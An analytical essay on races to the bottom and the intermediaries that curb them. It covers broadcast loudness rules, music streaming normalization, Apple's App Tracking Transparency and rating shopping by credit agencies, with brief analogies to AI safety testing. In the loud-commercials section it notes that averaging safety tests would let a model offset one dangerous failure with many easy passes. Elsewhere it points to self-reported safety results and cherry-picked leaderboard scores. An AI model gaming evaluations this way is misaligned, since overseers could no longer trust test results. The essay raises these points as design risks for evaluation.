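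Many American broadcasts also carry a label showing how loud the dialogue is, which the television set uses to bring the dialogue down to −31 LUFS. The set turns a program down by 19 dB if its dialogue is at −12 LUFS, and by 4 dB if it is at −27. If a commercial at −12 were falsely labeled −27, it would play 15 dB too loud. ATSC therefore considers it vital that a commercial's measured loudness match its label. On channels without such labels, a commercial has to come within 2 dB of the channel's target.

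These standards began as voluntary recommendations. Viewers commonly complained that commercials were much louder than the programs around them, according to the Federal Communications Commission's *Implementation of the Commercial Advertisement Loudness Mitigation (CALM) Act* (2012). The U.S. Congress's *Commercial Advertisement Loudness Mitigation Act* (2010), or CALM Act, ordered the commission to make A/85 and its successors mandatory for commercials carried by television stations, cable operators and other pay-TV distributors. The law does not regulate the loudness of programs.

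The CALM Act places the duty on intermediaries rather than advertisers. A broadcaster can refuse a commercial that is too loud or lower its volume before transmission. The law treats a company as compliant if it installs, uses and maintains the right equipment in a commercially reasonable way, so a single loud commercial does not necessarily put it in breach. Companies could also request a one-year delay, renewable once, if they showed that buying the equipment would cause financial hardship.

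The law did not cover streaming video. California has since closed part of that gap with SB 576, a law that extends the limit on loud commercials to streaming services (Governor of California, 2025). Fox Business' *California cracks down on loud streaming ads under new state law* reported that the rule would take effect on July 1, 2026. A week after that date, ATSC approved a new version of A/85 with guidance for streaming, which ATSC (2026) described as the first comprehensive update since 2013.

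### Normalization at playback

Music streaming services took another approach, which the CALM Act did not require. Spotify says it normalizes music to give people "a more consistent listening experience", since a playlist of old and new recordings would otherwise jump in volume from song to song. AES's *Loudness Normalization*, a guide from the Audio Engineering Society, likewise presents normalization as a way to avoid annoying listeners. A service therefore has its own reason to normalize, even if it does not care about dynamics. It can also normalize without turning away loud recordings. Spotify recommends that artists deliver recordings at −14 LUFS, but it accepts louder ones and gives advice on preparing them.

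Spotify measures the loudness of each recording when it arrives and leaves the file unchanged. During playback, the app adjusts the volume by a fixed amount to reach −14 LUFS. If a record company delivers a finished recording, or master, at −6 LUFS with peaks at −1 dB, the app turns it down by 8 dB, so it plays at −14 LUFS with peaks at −9 dB. A more dynamic master at −14 LUFS with peaks at −1 dB plays unchanged. The two sound equally loud on average, but the drum hits in the dynamic one can reach 8 dB higher. The first company gave up dynamics to make its master louder, but the app removes the extra volume and the lost dynamics are not restored.

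The same arithmetic favors songs with quiet sections. If a song stays at −8 LUFS throughout, Spotify turns it down by 6 dB and it plays at −14. A song that is half chorus at −8 and half verses at −14 measures about −10, so Spotify turns it down by only 4 dB. Its chorus then plays at −12, which is 2 dB louder than the first song.

When someone plays a whole album, Spotify adjusts it as a unit, which preserves the differences in loudness between tracks. In a playlist or a shuffled album, it adjusts each track separately, so a gentle ballad may play as loud as a rock song. The AES guide advises against adjusting tracks separately, citing studies that suggest a track should keep its album's adjustment even when it plays on its own.

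Paying subscribers can also choose a quieter target of −19 LUFS or a louder one of −11. The table shows how loud, in LUFS, three masters would play under Spotify's rules.

| Master | Not normalized | Quiet | Normal | Loud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 LUFS, peaks at −1 dB | −6 | −19 | −14 | −11 |
| −14 LUFS, peaks at −1 dB | −14 | −19 | −14 | −11 (with limiter) |
| −20 LUFS, peaks at −5 dB | −20 | −19 | −16 | −11 (with limiter) |

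At the normal setting, the quietest master reaches only −16 LUFS. Spotify keeps peaks at least 1 dB below the ceiling when it raises a track's volume, so it can turn this master up by only 4 dB. If the master's peaks were already at −1 dB, Spotify would not turn it up at all, and it would play 6 dB quieter than its competitors. The rule cancels the benefit of being louder than −14 LUFS, but a very dynamic recording below that level can still be at a disadvantage. At the loud setting, Spotify raises quiet masters to the target. It uses a limiter to hold down their peaks, which removes some of the dynamics that their engineers had preserved.

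Spotify does not normalize music in its web player or on third-party devices such as televisions and speakers. The master at −6 LUFS therefore plays 8 dB louder there than the one at −14. Listeners can also switch normalization off in the app, and some outlets, such as the online music store Bandcamp, don't normalize.

These gaps can influence a record company's decision even if they account for a small share of listening, because Spotify takes only one stereo master per track and plays it everywhere. A loud master gains nothing where Spotify normalizes but keeps its whole advantage elsewhere, so a company that thinks listeners won't miss the lost dynamics still has a reason to choose it.

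## What happened to loudness after normalization

Normalization did not end the loudness war, although many articles about music production say it did. Ian Shepherd, a British mastering engineer who campaigns for more dynamic records, once expected that it would. He wrote a post in 2009 called "How Spotify will end the Loudness Wars", and in 2015 he announced that YouTube had finally ended the war. By 2024 he conceded that he had been "more than a little over-optimistic", because mainstream releases still routinely reached −8 LUFS or louder. A new Beatles single measured −6 LUFS, even though an article in The Conversation described the band as famous enough to opt out of the race.

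Measurements of released music mostly support his later view. Records stopped getting louder, but hits remain much louder than in 1990. The increase stopped before normalization was common on streaming services, so it is unclear how much the services contributed.

### The turning point in 2007

*The MIR Perspective on the Evolution of Dynamics in Mainstream Music* (Deruty and Pachet, 2015) used music information retrieval (MIR), the analysis of music by computer, to measure 7,200 tracks released between 1967 and 2014. The sample had 150 tracks from each year, taken from the albums rated highest on a review site. Loudness started to climb around 1990, and the median peaked in 2007. The use of limiting peaked in 2006, and the gap between a track's peaks and its average level was narrowest in 2008.

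YouTube began to normalize only around 2015. Karabiber and Karahasanoğlu (2023) date Spotify's −14 LUFS standard to 2017 in *Streaming Servislerinin Normalizasyon Uygulamalarının Türkiye’deki Popüler Müzik Şarkılarına Etkileri*, a study of normalization and Turkish pop songs. Apple's iTunes already offered a similar feature, Sound Check, before then. But Apple Music still left it off for many existing users in 2023, according to *Ian Shepherd On Loudness & Dynamics*, an interview by Houghton (2023).

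Something else must therefore have started the reversal, possibly a backlash among listeners and musicians. In 2008, critics attacked Metallica's album *Death Magnetic* for its audible distortion. Karabiber and Karahasanoğlu recount that in the same year the mastering engineer Bob Ludwig offered the producers of a Guns N' Roses album three versions and was surprised when they chose the least compressed.

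Record makers may also have reached a practical limit on loudness, since making an already loud master louder adds distortion. Shepherd finds that beyond a certain point it is very hard to make a recording sound good. Each extra decibel therefore hurts the record maker more, until the harm exceeds the expected gain. A race can stop for this reason without any intermediary, but by then the competitors have given up most of what they had to lose.

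Deruty and Pachet also fitted a curve to the years after the peak and extended it until it crossed the pre-1990 median. They projected that loudness would return to its old level by 2020 and that the gap between peaks and average level would recover by 2026. The forecast relied on only about seven years of decline, and later measurements of hit songs do not support it.

### Hits in 2010 and 2020

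In *From Data to Hits*, Țînț and Drăgulin (2025) measured the top 30 songs from *Billboard*'s year-end charts for 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2020. They also calculated each song's peak-to-loudness ratio, the distance between its highest peak and its average loudness. A heavily compressed song has a low ratio.

| Year | Average loudness (LUFS) | Average peak-to-loudness ratio (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | −12.5 | 12.6 |
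| 2000 | about −9.5 | 10.6 |
| 2010 | −8.0 | 9.3 |
| 2020 | −8.8 | 9.3 |

(The loudness for 2000 follows from the average of −9.7 for all 120 songs.)

Hits became 4.5 LUFS louder between 1990 and 2010, then 0.8 LUFS quieter by 2020, which reversed less than a fifth of the increase. The ratio of peak level to loudness did not change from 2010 to 2020, so the peaks must have fallen by the same amount. Engineers in 2020 were delivering recordings as dense as those of 2010, at a slightly lower volume.

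Some of the gap between the forecast and these results may come from the choice of music, since chart hits differ from critics' favorites. Thirty songs a year is also a small sample. Țînț and Drăgulin bought all the songs from Apple Music, and some of the older ones may be later, louder remasters. The loudest of the 120, at −4.2 LUFS, was a 1990 hit by the band Nelson. If remasters raised the 1990 average, the real increase was larger than the table shows.

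Țînț and Drăgulin attribute the slight decline in loudness after 2010 to normalization but did not test this explanation. Comparing two charts ten years apart cannot separate the effect of normalization from a decline that had begun in 2007, or from changes in musical style. Normalization may still have prevented a new escalation, but nobody can measure how loud the hits of 2020 would have been without it.

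Two much larger collections do not settle the question either. Grimm (2019), in *Analyzing Loudness Aspects of 4.2 Million Musical Albums*, worked with the streaming service Tidal and found evidence of how the loudness war had developed. But he wanted to find the best playback level for streaming and did not set out to test whether normalization had changed the records themselves. He recommended that services adjust each album as a unit, and Tidal did so.

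*Exploring trends in audio mixes and masters* (Mourgela, Quinton and colleagues, 2024) analyzed about 150,000 masters uploaded to MixCheck Studio, a free website that checks recordings before release. About 79 percent were louder than Spotify's target of −14 LUFS, and 92 percent were louder than the −16 LUFS that Apple Music recommends. More than half contained some clipping. The site mainly serves amateurs, and their masters clustered near −14, so amateurs may pay more attention to the published target than the makers of hits do. But without similar data from before normalization, we can't tell whether amateurs' masters used to be louder.

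One small study reports a much bigger change, but its 2022 figure reflects Spotify's volume adjustment, not the loudness of the masters. Karabiber and Karahasanoğlu compared ten popular Turkish songs from each of 2012, 2016 and 2022, and reported average loudness of −9.3, −8.4 and −14 LUFS. They measured the older songs from files supplied by a music producers' association, but measured the 2022 songs during playback in Spotify's own player, with normalization on. Nine of the ten came out at exactly −14, Spotify's target. When the researchers switched to the Loud setting, eight came out at exactly −11.

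Their peak-to-loudness ratios are more informative, because turning a song down lowers its peaks and its average loudness equally. The figures for individual songs average 10.2 dB in 2012 and 10.1 in 2022, although the paper's summary gives 11 for 2012. If the peaks of the 2022 songs originally reached 0 dB, the masters averaged about −10 LUFS. Dynamics may have recovered slightly after 2016, when the reported ratio was 9.3 dB, but the results for that year mistakenly include two songs from 2012, and ten songs are too few to show such a small change. Karabiber and Karahasanoğlu concluded that normalization had no important effect on dynamics.

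### Why record makers still choose loudness

Shepherd thinks the most likely reason for loud masters is that not everyone hears normalized music. CDs, for example, always play at their original level. He estimates that about one listener in five hears music without normalization. A year earlier, he gave Houghton a slightly higher estimate of coverage, between 80 and 90 percent, based mainly on his belief that YouTube has about four times as many music listeners as all other streaming services combined.

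The formula for neutralizing rules shows why 80 percent coverage may not be enough. Suppose a record company expects a loud master to earn an extra $100,000 without normalization. If services cancel the whole advantage for 80 percent of listeners, the company can still expect an extra $20,000 from the rest. If it thinks the lost dynamics will cost it $30,000, it should choose the dynamic master. If it thinks they will cost only $10,000, it still expects to gain $10,000 from the loud master, and coverage would have to exceed 90 percent for it to prefer the dynamic one.

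Coverage of 80 percent is enough only if the company thinks the private cost of loudness is more than a fifth of the gain. Many engineers believe that loud masters still sound louder after normalization. If services canceled only 90 percent of the advantage where they normalize, the cost would have to exceed 28 percent of the gain. Shepherd has heard this effect too, and he thinks that LUFS values alone rarely explain fully how loud a master sounds. But when he listens closely to such masters, he nearly always finds that something besides their high measured level makes them seem louder, such as the balance of bass and treble or the contrast between verse and chorus.

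This calculation depends on what record makers believe, and they may be badly wrong. According to Shepherd, researchers have found no connection between a record's loudness and its commercial success, but major labels and artists who are sure that loudness sells still put intense pressure on engineers. He told Houghton that he had tested this himself with a playlist of the UK's top 50 on SoundCloud, which did not normalize music at the time. The first song he heard was 6 to 8 dB louder than the second, and the difference did not seem to have hurt the quieter song. One playlist is weak evidence, but it fits with Vickers' earlier doubts about whether loudness increases sales.

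Engineers also work in conditions that make loudness seem more valuable than it is. When Shepherd polled members of an audio group on Facebook, more than 75 percent of the artists, engineers and producers said they turned normalization off to hear music "as it really is". He puts the figure for ordinary fans at 17 percent. The poll was informal, but it suggests that many engineers judge masters as they would sound in a market with no coverage, where a quiet master sounds weak next to everyone else's. In the example, the loud master then seems to be worth $90,000 more than the dynamic one, net of cost, although the real difference is $10,000.

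Shepherd helped develop a free website, Loudness Penalty, that can correct such mistakes. It shows engineers how far each streaming service will turn their master down and lets them hear the result. He told Houghton that this persuades people far better than presenting them with facts. Even so, he described loudness as "more polarised" than before, with some people releasing music louder than ever and others mastering at −14. Good information seems to have changed some engineers' minds but not what most of the industry does.

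Another reason is that many musicians now regard loudness as part of their genre's sound. The older data give this little support, since Deruty and Pachet found that a track's level depended much more on its year of release than on its genre. Most trip-hop, for example, dates from the mid-1990s, when records in general were getting louder, which may explain why it seems like a naturally loud style. But their data end in 2014, and musicians who grew up with dense recordings may like them even without the competition that produced them.

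If people like the dense sound of loud music, loudness may have no downside for those who choose it, or may even benefit them, and removing its competitive advantage will not bring dynamics back. Shepherd himself enjoys at least one extremely loud track, Skrillex's "Bangarang", which measures about −5 LUFS. He points out that engineers can get the same dense sound at a lower level by lowering the limiter's ceiling, which would reduce the measured loudness but leave the music just as compressed. Mastering engineers often have no choice anyway, because the mix they receive is already very loud and clients rarely approve a quieter master.

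AI developers could form a similar habit. One that has released several models after brief testing may come to see brief testing as normal.

Music also has an admission rule. Dolby specifies that recordings in its surround-sound format, Atmos, should be no louder than −18 LUFS. Several British engineers told Shepherd that a recording is rejected if it exceeds the limit by even 0.1 dB. He says that two Taylor Swift albums came out at −18 in Atmos but −7 in stereo. The songs, artist and label were the same, so the difference in rules plausibly explains much of the gap. Shepherd once expected artists to rebel against a fixed limit, but he reports that they have accepted this one.

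The comparison is only suggestive, because it comes from one engineer and because Atmos differs from stereo in other ways. Dolby needs the spare room below the ceiling to adapt each recording to different speakers and headphones, so it has a technical reason to enforce its limit. Record companies also make a separate master for Atmos, so they can comply there while keeping the loud stereo version for everyone else. By contrast, if a developer sold the same AI model through every channel and one important distributor demanded more safety testing, the developer would have to do the testing once, and customers elsewhere would benefit too.

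### Loud commercials after the CALM Act

Television regulators had a simpler task than streaming services, because they only had to stop commercials from being louder than the programs around them. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) reports in *Updates to the Commission’s Rules Implementing the Commercial Advertisement Loudness Mitigation Act* (2025) that complaints dropped significantly in the first few years after its rules took effect in December 2012. But it still received about 750 complaints about loud commercials on broadcast, cable and satellite television in 2022, about 825 in 2023 and at least 1,700 in 2024.

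Complaint counts are a poor substitute for loudness measurements because they depend on how many people know where to complain and bother to do so. The FCC published no figures on how loud the commercials were. Trade groups challenged the count, according to Communications Daily's *Industry Groups Say FCC Can't Tighten Calm Act Rules*. NCTA, which represents cable companies, said its members had received few complaints in 2024. It also blamed the "cinema" modes on home audio equipment, which make loud sounds louder. The National Association of Broadcasters objected that the data did not show which stations or programmers the complaints concerned. The early drop in complaints suggests that the rules helped, but the later rise could reflect louder commercials, new equipment or more willingness to complain.

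Advertisers may also have learned to get around the rule. The FCC mentions anecdotal reports that some commercials open with exceptionally loud sounds and then become quieter, so that their average loudness stays within the limit. For example, a 30-second commercial that has to average −24 LUFS can play at −18 LUFS for the first five seconds if it stays at −28 LUFS for the rest. The opening is then 6 dB above the target, just when the viewer's ears are used to the program.

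The FCC notes that the standard leaves complete silence out of the average but counts very quiet passages. Stricter thresholds for quiet passages would not necessarily prevent the trick. The ITU's meter discards sounds more than 10 dB below the average, but the quiet part of this commercial is only 4 dB below it. A separate limit on the loudest few seconds would work better, and the FCC asked whether the standard should use something other than a simple average. An intermediary that averaged the results of many safety tests would give AI developers a similar opportunity, because a model could make up for one dangerous failure by passing many easy tests.

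Enforcement also gives advertisers some room. The FCC contacts a station or pay-TV company only after finding a pattern of complaints, and the company then has 30 days to check a full day of programming. Companies can largely rely on outside programmers' own certifications for the commercials those programmers supply. Viewers who want the FCC to act must give details of each violation, which the Hearing Loss Association of America called an undue burden.

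The FCC's notice asked for ideas but proposed no specific new rules. Communications Daily reported that the cable and broadcasting groups told the commission it had no authority to go beyond the industry's own standard. About 100 consumers had commented by the April 2025 deadline, and most appeared to want stricter rules. One viewer wrote that commercials sometimes woke his baby. The FCC does not appear to have issued an order since.

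Meanwhile, many viewers were moving to streaming services, which the CALM Act did not cover. The FCC noticed growing complaints about commercials on these services but was unsure whether it had the power to act. A trade group whose members include Disney and Netflix argued that it lacked that power. The group added that streaming services often have no direct control over the volume, since outside networks such as Google Ads insert the commercials as finished audio files. A service could presumably still measure each file and turn it down, as Spotify does with songs.

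California acted first with SB 576, which has held video streaming services to the FCC's loudness rules for television since July 2026 (Nevada Broadcasters Association, *This Week in Regulation for Broadcasters*, 2025). According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the law did not apply to YouTube, TikTok or Instagram Reels, where users upload the videos, or to music and podcast services.

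Governor Gavin Newsom signed a second law, SB 96, on September 28, 2026, to cover music and podcast services, according to *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026). According to the committee analysis, the bill also covers user-generated video. LegiScan's *CA SB96* (2026) records that no group had registered opposition and that the state Senate passed the bill 40 to 0. An amended version set a start date of January 1, 2027. Both laws extend the federal rules to more services without changing how those rules measure loudness, so a commercial that starts loud and ends quiet could still comply.

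## App stores: minimum standards set by a gatekeeper

Record companies lose little by obeying Dolby's loudness limit for Atmos. App stores, which now carry AI apps, also set minimum standards, some of which cost companies a great deal of money. The best-studied example is App Tracking Transparency, which Apple began to enforce on iPhones and iPads in April 2021. An app now has to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. The rule disrupted a competition in which apps collected more and more data about their users.

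### The competition for data

Many free apps make their money from advertising. Advertisers pay more to reach people whose interests they know, so an app that helps them track its users across other apps and websites earns more from the same audience. It can spend the extra money on new features or marketing, and a competitor that protects its users' privacy falls behind. Most users never notice the difference because the tracking happens in the background.

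European law already required apps to obtain consent for most tracking. *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues, 2022), a study of how Apple's rules changed apps, cites earlier research finding that many apps never asked for it. Besides competition, one reason was that developers build apps with ready-made code from companies such as Google and Facebook, and often don't know everything this code collects. Some of the tracking therefore came from inattention, which changing developers' incentives would not necessarily fix.

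### From the prompt to the store's exit

Advertising companies used to recognize iPhones by an advertising identifier, a random code unique to each device. If a game and a shopping app sent a company the same code, the company knew that one person used both. *Explaining App Tracking Transparency* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Apple introduced the identifier in 2012 along with a setting to limit its use, which few people changed.

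App Tracking Transparency reversed the default by requiring apps to get permission before tracking users. The developer writes a sentence explaining the reason for tracking, and the phone displays it in a standard message with two buttons, "Allow" and "Ask App Not to Track". The message appears only once per app. If the user refuses, the phone gives the app a string of zeros in place of the identifier. Users can also refuse all apps at once in the settings. Apps may not reward people for agreeing or withhold features from those who don't.

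Apple defines tracking as linking data from an app with data from other companies' apps, websites or offline records in order to target or measure advertising. Sharing data with data brokers also counts. A company that uses only what it learns from its own apps doesn't need permission.

Apple enforces the prompt by reviewing apps and updates before they reach the store. Under Apple's *User Privacy and Data Use*, a page of rules for developers, Apple may reject an app that identifies devices in forbidden ways, even if another company wrote the offending code. Apple can also remove an app from the store. According to AdGuard's *Apple fights fingerprinting*, it nearly removed Uber's app after the app was caught extracting iPhone serial numbers.

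The system therefore combines both kinds of rule. App review is an admission rule. Sending zeros works like a neutralizing rule, because the app stays in the store but loses an advantage.

### What changed inside the apps

In early figures, between 11 and 15 percent of people agreed to tracking, though other early counts cited by Kollnig and colleagues range from 5 to 40 percent. Rijo quotes an estimate by Kraft and colleagues that the share of American users whom apps could track fell from 72.6 to 17.9 percent. Agreement has recovered somewhat since then, but most people clearly did not want tracking enough to agree to it.

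The change hurt the largest advertising companies. In February 2022, Meta's finance chief, David Wehner, told investors it would cost the company about $10 billion that year. Meta had an interest in blaming Apple for slower growth, so the figure may be high. The Financial Times had earlier estimated a combined cost of nearly $10 billion for Snap, Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. As Kollnig and colleagues note, the newspaper also reported that companies found the effect smaller than they had feared.

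Kollnig and colleagues started with 12,000 free apps from the British App Store and found 1,759 that developers had since updated under the new rules. They compared each app's version from before iOS 14, the 2020 release of Apple's phone software, with the version available in October 2021. After excluding 74 apps that would not install or run properly, they searched the code of the rest for known tracking libraries, the ready-made components that send data to other companies. They also opened each app for 30 seconds without touching the screen and recorded the data it sent. They ran the old versions on an iPhone that allowed tracking and the new ones on an iPhone set to refuse it.

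| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Apps that sent the advertising identifier | 26.0% | 0% |
| Apps with at least one tracking library | 86.4% | 87.5% |
| Average number of tracking libraries | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| Average number of tracking domains contacted | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| Apps that sent the phone's model | 60.2% | 74.5% |
| Apps that sent the version of iOS | 79.9% | 86.9% |

The first row shows that no app obtained the identifier from the phone where tracking was refused. But developers kept nearly all of their tracking code, much as record makers kept their dense masters after normalization. Only a small minority used settings that make the code collect less, although their share grew. For example, among apps with Facebook's library, the share that delayed sending users' activity data to Facebook rose from 6.7 to 12.5 percent.

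The increase in domains is less alarming than it looks, because a single Google address could account for more than half of it. Almost half of the new versions contacted that address, compared with 4 percent of the old ones, and Kollnig and colleagues attribute this mostly to Google reorganizing its own services. The study covers only apps that existed before the rule, and developers who started afterward may have designed their apps differently.

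### The identifier and the fingerprint

Without the identifier, a company can still try fingerprinting, which means recognizing a device by its other traits. Suppose one phone in 20 is a certain model, one in 10 runs a certain version of iOS, and one in 50 has a certain combination of carrier and language. If these traits are independent, only one phone in 10,000 has all three. Adding the phone's internet address may narrow the search to a single household.

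Apple forbids fingerprinting, which identifies a device by its combination of traits, even if the user agrees to tracking. But apps need some of these traits to work properly, so Apple can't withhold them all. And a company can combine the traits on its own servers, where Apple can't see this happen.

Kollnig and colleagues found nine apps that obtained a shared identifier from the servers of Umeng, a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba, even though the phone was set to refuse tracking. The researchers told Apple in November 2021, and Apple promised to investigate. In February 2022, they found that some of the apps were still fetching the identifier. Others were contacting a new Umeng address and encrypting the exchange more heavily, so the researchers could no longer read it. They did not see the same behavior on newer versions of iOS, but they could test only about ten apps there.

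Apple enforces the ban to some extent. In April 2021, just before the prompt became mandatory, it rejected several apps over fingerprinting code, including the ride-hailing app Heetch and apps that used code from the measurement company Adjust, according to AppleInsider's *Apple rejecting apps that collect data for 'device fingerprinting'*. Apple later began requiring developers to choose an approved reason for using any iOS function that could help with fingerprinting, as its *What's new in privacy on the App Store* explains. This gives reviewers something to check, but developers still report the reason themselves.

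Five years after those first rejections, developers were still submitting such code. *Apple Rejection*, a notice that a developer posted on Apple's website, concerns an update to the Macy's shopping app. Apple's reviewers wrote in March 2026 that the app contained fingerprinting functions, in services such as AppsFlyer, and told the developer to remove them. Asking users for permission would not solve the problem. Apple can evidently find some fingerprinting code inside an app, but nobody outside the industry knows how much fingerprinting happens on servers. In the earlier formula, Apple captures the whole advantage that apps gained from the identifier and an unknown share of the advantage they gain from fingerprinting.

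### Labels that developers fill in themselves

At about the same time, Apple also introduced "privacy nutrition labels," which list the kinds of data an app collects so that people can compare apps before downloading them. The labels rely entirely on what developers report.

Kollnig and colleagues compared the labels with what the apps did. About 22 percent of the apps claimed to collect no data. Of these, 80 percent contained at least one tracking library, and 69 percent contacted a known tracking company as soon as the researchers opened them. The 80 percent figure may overstate the problem, because an app can include code it never runs, but the 69 percent figure comes from actual traffic. Only three of the apps that claimed to collect nothing were in the App Store's charts, so the false claims came mainly from less popular apps.

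Many of these developers may not have known what their borrowed code was doing. Inaccurate labels can still put an honest developer at a disadvantage, because its label lists everything it collects while a careless rival's label is blank. Kollnig and colleagues suggest that Apple could reduce the errors by analyzing apps' code automatically, which would mean checking the claims itself.

### Apple's own advertising

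Apple also sells advertising in the App Store and in its News and Stocks apps. When it began to require other companies to ask users for permission to track them, it didn't ask permission for its own personalized ads. It added a separate prompt for those ads in September 2021. Apple argues that it doesn't need the tracking prompt because its ads use only data from its own services and never use the advertising identifier.

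Kollnig and colleagues found that Apple's App Store collected the phone's serial number, an identifier linked to the user's Apple account, and a device identifier that other developers have been unable to read since 2013. This collection is consistent with Apple's definition of tracking, but Apple wrote the definition. Apple says it shows ads only to groups of at least 5,000 people with similar interests. The researchers also cited early reports that Apple's share of the advertising market had tripled. They concluded that the rules had improved privacy but concentrated data in fewer companies, since Google and Facebook could also keep using what they learned from their own services.

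The two prompts also ordered their buttons differently. The writer Nick Heer, quoted in *App Tracking Transparency Changes in Germany* (Tsai, 2026), pointed out that "Ask App Not to Track" was the top button in the prompt for other companies' apps, while the button for refusing was at the bottom of the prompt for Apple's own ads.

In March 2025, France fined Apple €150 million over its tracking prompt, the first such fine by any antitrust regulator, Loeve and Foo reported for Reuters. In *Targeted advertising*, the Autorité de la concurrence, the French competition regulator, accepted that protecting privacy was a legitimate aim but objected to how Apple pursued it. Apple's prompt did not satisfy French privacy law, so publishers had to display a second consent window. Users could refuse tracking in one step but had to agree twice to allow it, while Apple asked only once about its own ads.

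If 60 percent of people agreed to each request and their answers were independent, Apple, which asks once, would obtain consent from 60 percent of its users. Another company, which has to ask twice, would obtain it from only 36 percent. The real gap would be smaller, because someone who agrees once is more likely to agree again. According to the French authority, small publishers suffered most because they had little data of their own. France's data protection regulator advised that Apple could fix the double consent with minor changes and protect users just as well.

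The Italian Competition Authority (2025) fined Apple a further €98.6 million that December, also mainly over double consent. Apple said it would appeal and defended its "strong privacy protections", according to TechCentral.ie's *Italy fines Apple nearly €100m over app privacy feature* (2025). In London, a lawsuit on behalf of app developers now seeks £2 billion. *UK App Tracking Transparency Lawsuit* (Tsai, 2026) reprints Apple's response that it is "bound by the exact same requirements as all developers". That may be literally true, but a requirement that applies only to other companies' data burdens Apple very little.

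### Where the cases and the prompt stand

In August 2026, Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, settled its case against Apple without imposing a fine, making Apple's promises legally binding for seven years. Apple agreed to remove the word "tracking" and a warning symbol of a hand from the German prompt, and to give publishers up to 4,000 characters to explain why they want the data, according to PPC Land's *Apple faces four-month deadline to redesign ATT prompt in Germany* (2026). Apps may show the new prompt to people who refused the old one, and may ask again a year after each answer. Apple conceded no wrongdoing, according to Rijo's *Apple's German ATT deal lets apps re-ask users who already said no* (2026).

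The advertising industry and privacy advocates both criticized the settlement. MLex's *Apple's app tracking changes don't fix antitrust harm, say German associations* (2026) reports the industry's complaint that many developers will still have to ask for consent twice, while Apple can continue to use some data without it. *Kartellamt verpflichtet Apple zu manipulativem Design* (Reuter, 2026), a commentary on the digital rights site netzpolitik.org, argues that the authority watered down a warning that protected users well. This objection has some force, because the authority could have required Apple to make the prompt for its own ads equally discouraging. The settlement instead mostly makes it easier for other companies to get consent.

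Poland followed in October 2026 with a binding decision that also requires changes to the feature, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Competition authority investigation into Apple over alleged abuse of a dominant position*. In France, the Paris Court of Appeal has ruled on a procedural question but not on the fine, according to the timeline in *Apple fined €150M over App Tracking Transparency*.

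None of these cases has ended the obligation to ask. In September 2026, Apple told developers that a redesigned prompt, with buttons labeled "Allow" and "Reject", would be the only version available in Germany, France, Italy, Poland and Romania from iOS 27.2. Developers elsewhere in the European Union may choose it (Rijo 2026, *5 EU countries lose Apple's standard tracking prompt for a redesigned one*). Apple's deadline in Germany is four months after it receives the decision, which is dated August 13, so it cannot fall before mid-December. It is too early to know how many more people will agree to tracking.

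### What an admission rule needs

Apple could impose its rule because, in most countries, developers can reach ordinary iPhone users only through the App Store. The Italian authority called Apple's position "super-dominant". Some companies did move advertising money to Android phones, according to reports that Kollnig and colleagues cite, but advertisers were reluctant to give up on iPhone owners, who are among the wealthiest customers. Exclusion can work at low coverage, as the earlier arithmetic showed, but a store with strong rivals would still have risked losing its most popular apps to them. Apple's dominance also attracted antitrust authorities, who might have had fewer objections if Apple had held its own advertising to the same standard.

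A gatekeeper also needs a check that it can run itself. Apple doesn't have to trust anyone to withhold the identifier, because its software does this on every phone. Its reviewers can find fingerprinting code in an app but can't inspect a distant server. Its privacy labels, which developers fill in themselves, were often wrong because nobody systematically compared them with the apps. A distributor of AI models that accepted developers' own safety reports would be relying on a check more like the privacy labels than like withholding the identifier.

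A gatekeeper has to be willing to lose sellers, and the evidence on Apple is mixed. Apple postponed enforcing its tracking rule in September 2020 after developers and advertisers objected, but went ahead in April 2021 despite the cost to Meta. It nearly removed Uber from the store but let it stay. Rejecting an update, as Apple did with Macy's, is a milder step, because the previous version normally remains available. It was also easier for Apple to be strict about tracking because other advertising companies lost most of the revenue, while its own advertising business was growing.

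## Credit rating agencies: intermediaries that fed the race

Credit rating agencies have less power over the companies they rate than Apple has over app developers. Apple can reject an app because most developers have no other way to reach iPhone users, but a borrower that dislikes one agency's rating can often go to another. Since the 1970s, borrowers have also paid most of the agencies' fees. Competition for their business gave agencies a reason to make careless borrowing look safe, when they could have made it more expensive by giving it low ratings.

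### From a book for investors to a rule in the law

A credit rating is an agency's assessment of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and how much investors would recover if it didn't. Agencies rate companies and individual bonds, which are loans that investors can trade. Standard & Poor's (S&P) ratings run from AAA, the safest, down to D, for default. Each step, such as from A− to A, is called a notch. Bonds rated BBB− or better are "investment grade", and the rest are speculative, or junk.

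John Moody published the first ratings of securities in 1909, in a book that he sold to investors. The ratings were useful before any law or regulation required anyone to use them. *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2024) found that they moved bond yields, the returns that investors demand, and narrowed the gap between what informed and uninformed investors knew.

Regulators later wanted to stop banks, insurers and pension funds from taking too much risk with other people's money. They could not examine tens of thousands of bonds themselves, but the agencies already graded them on a single well-known scale. Becker and Milbourn (2011) explain in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* that many rules now depend on that scale. Insurers must hold more capital to absorb losses on low-rated bonds, and some investors are allowed to hold only investment-grade bonds.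 In 1975, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) created a category of officially recognized agencies whose ratings counted under such rules. A high rating became valuable to a borrower even if nobody believed it, because it determined who could buy the bond.

At about the same time, the agencies began charging bond issuers instead of investors. They had sold their ratings to investors, but cheap photocopying made it easy for subscribers to share them. Moody's made the change in 1970 and S&P in 1974. This benefited investors, who could now use the ratings for free. But issuers prefer high ratings to accurate ones, because a high rating lowers the interest they pay.

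### Shopping and catering

Rating shopping means seeking several ratings and using or publishing only the most favorable. It inflates published ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose two agencies independently rate the same bond, and each is right on average but makes normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one notch. The higher rating equals the average of the two plus half the gap between them. Over many bonds, the average is correct and the gap averages 2/√π, or about 1.13 notches, so the higher rating is about 0.56 notch too high on average.

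The bias grows with the number of agencies, and publishing two ratings instead of one only reduces it:

| Agencies consulted | Average bias if the issuer publishes the best rating | Average bias if it publishes the best two |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 notch | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 notch | 0.42 notch |
| 4 | 1.03 notches | 0.66 notch |

The same arithmetic would favor an AI developer that privately tested several versions of a model on a leaderboard and published the best score.

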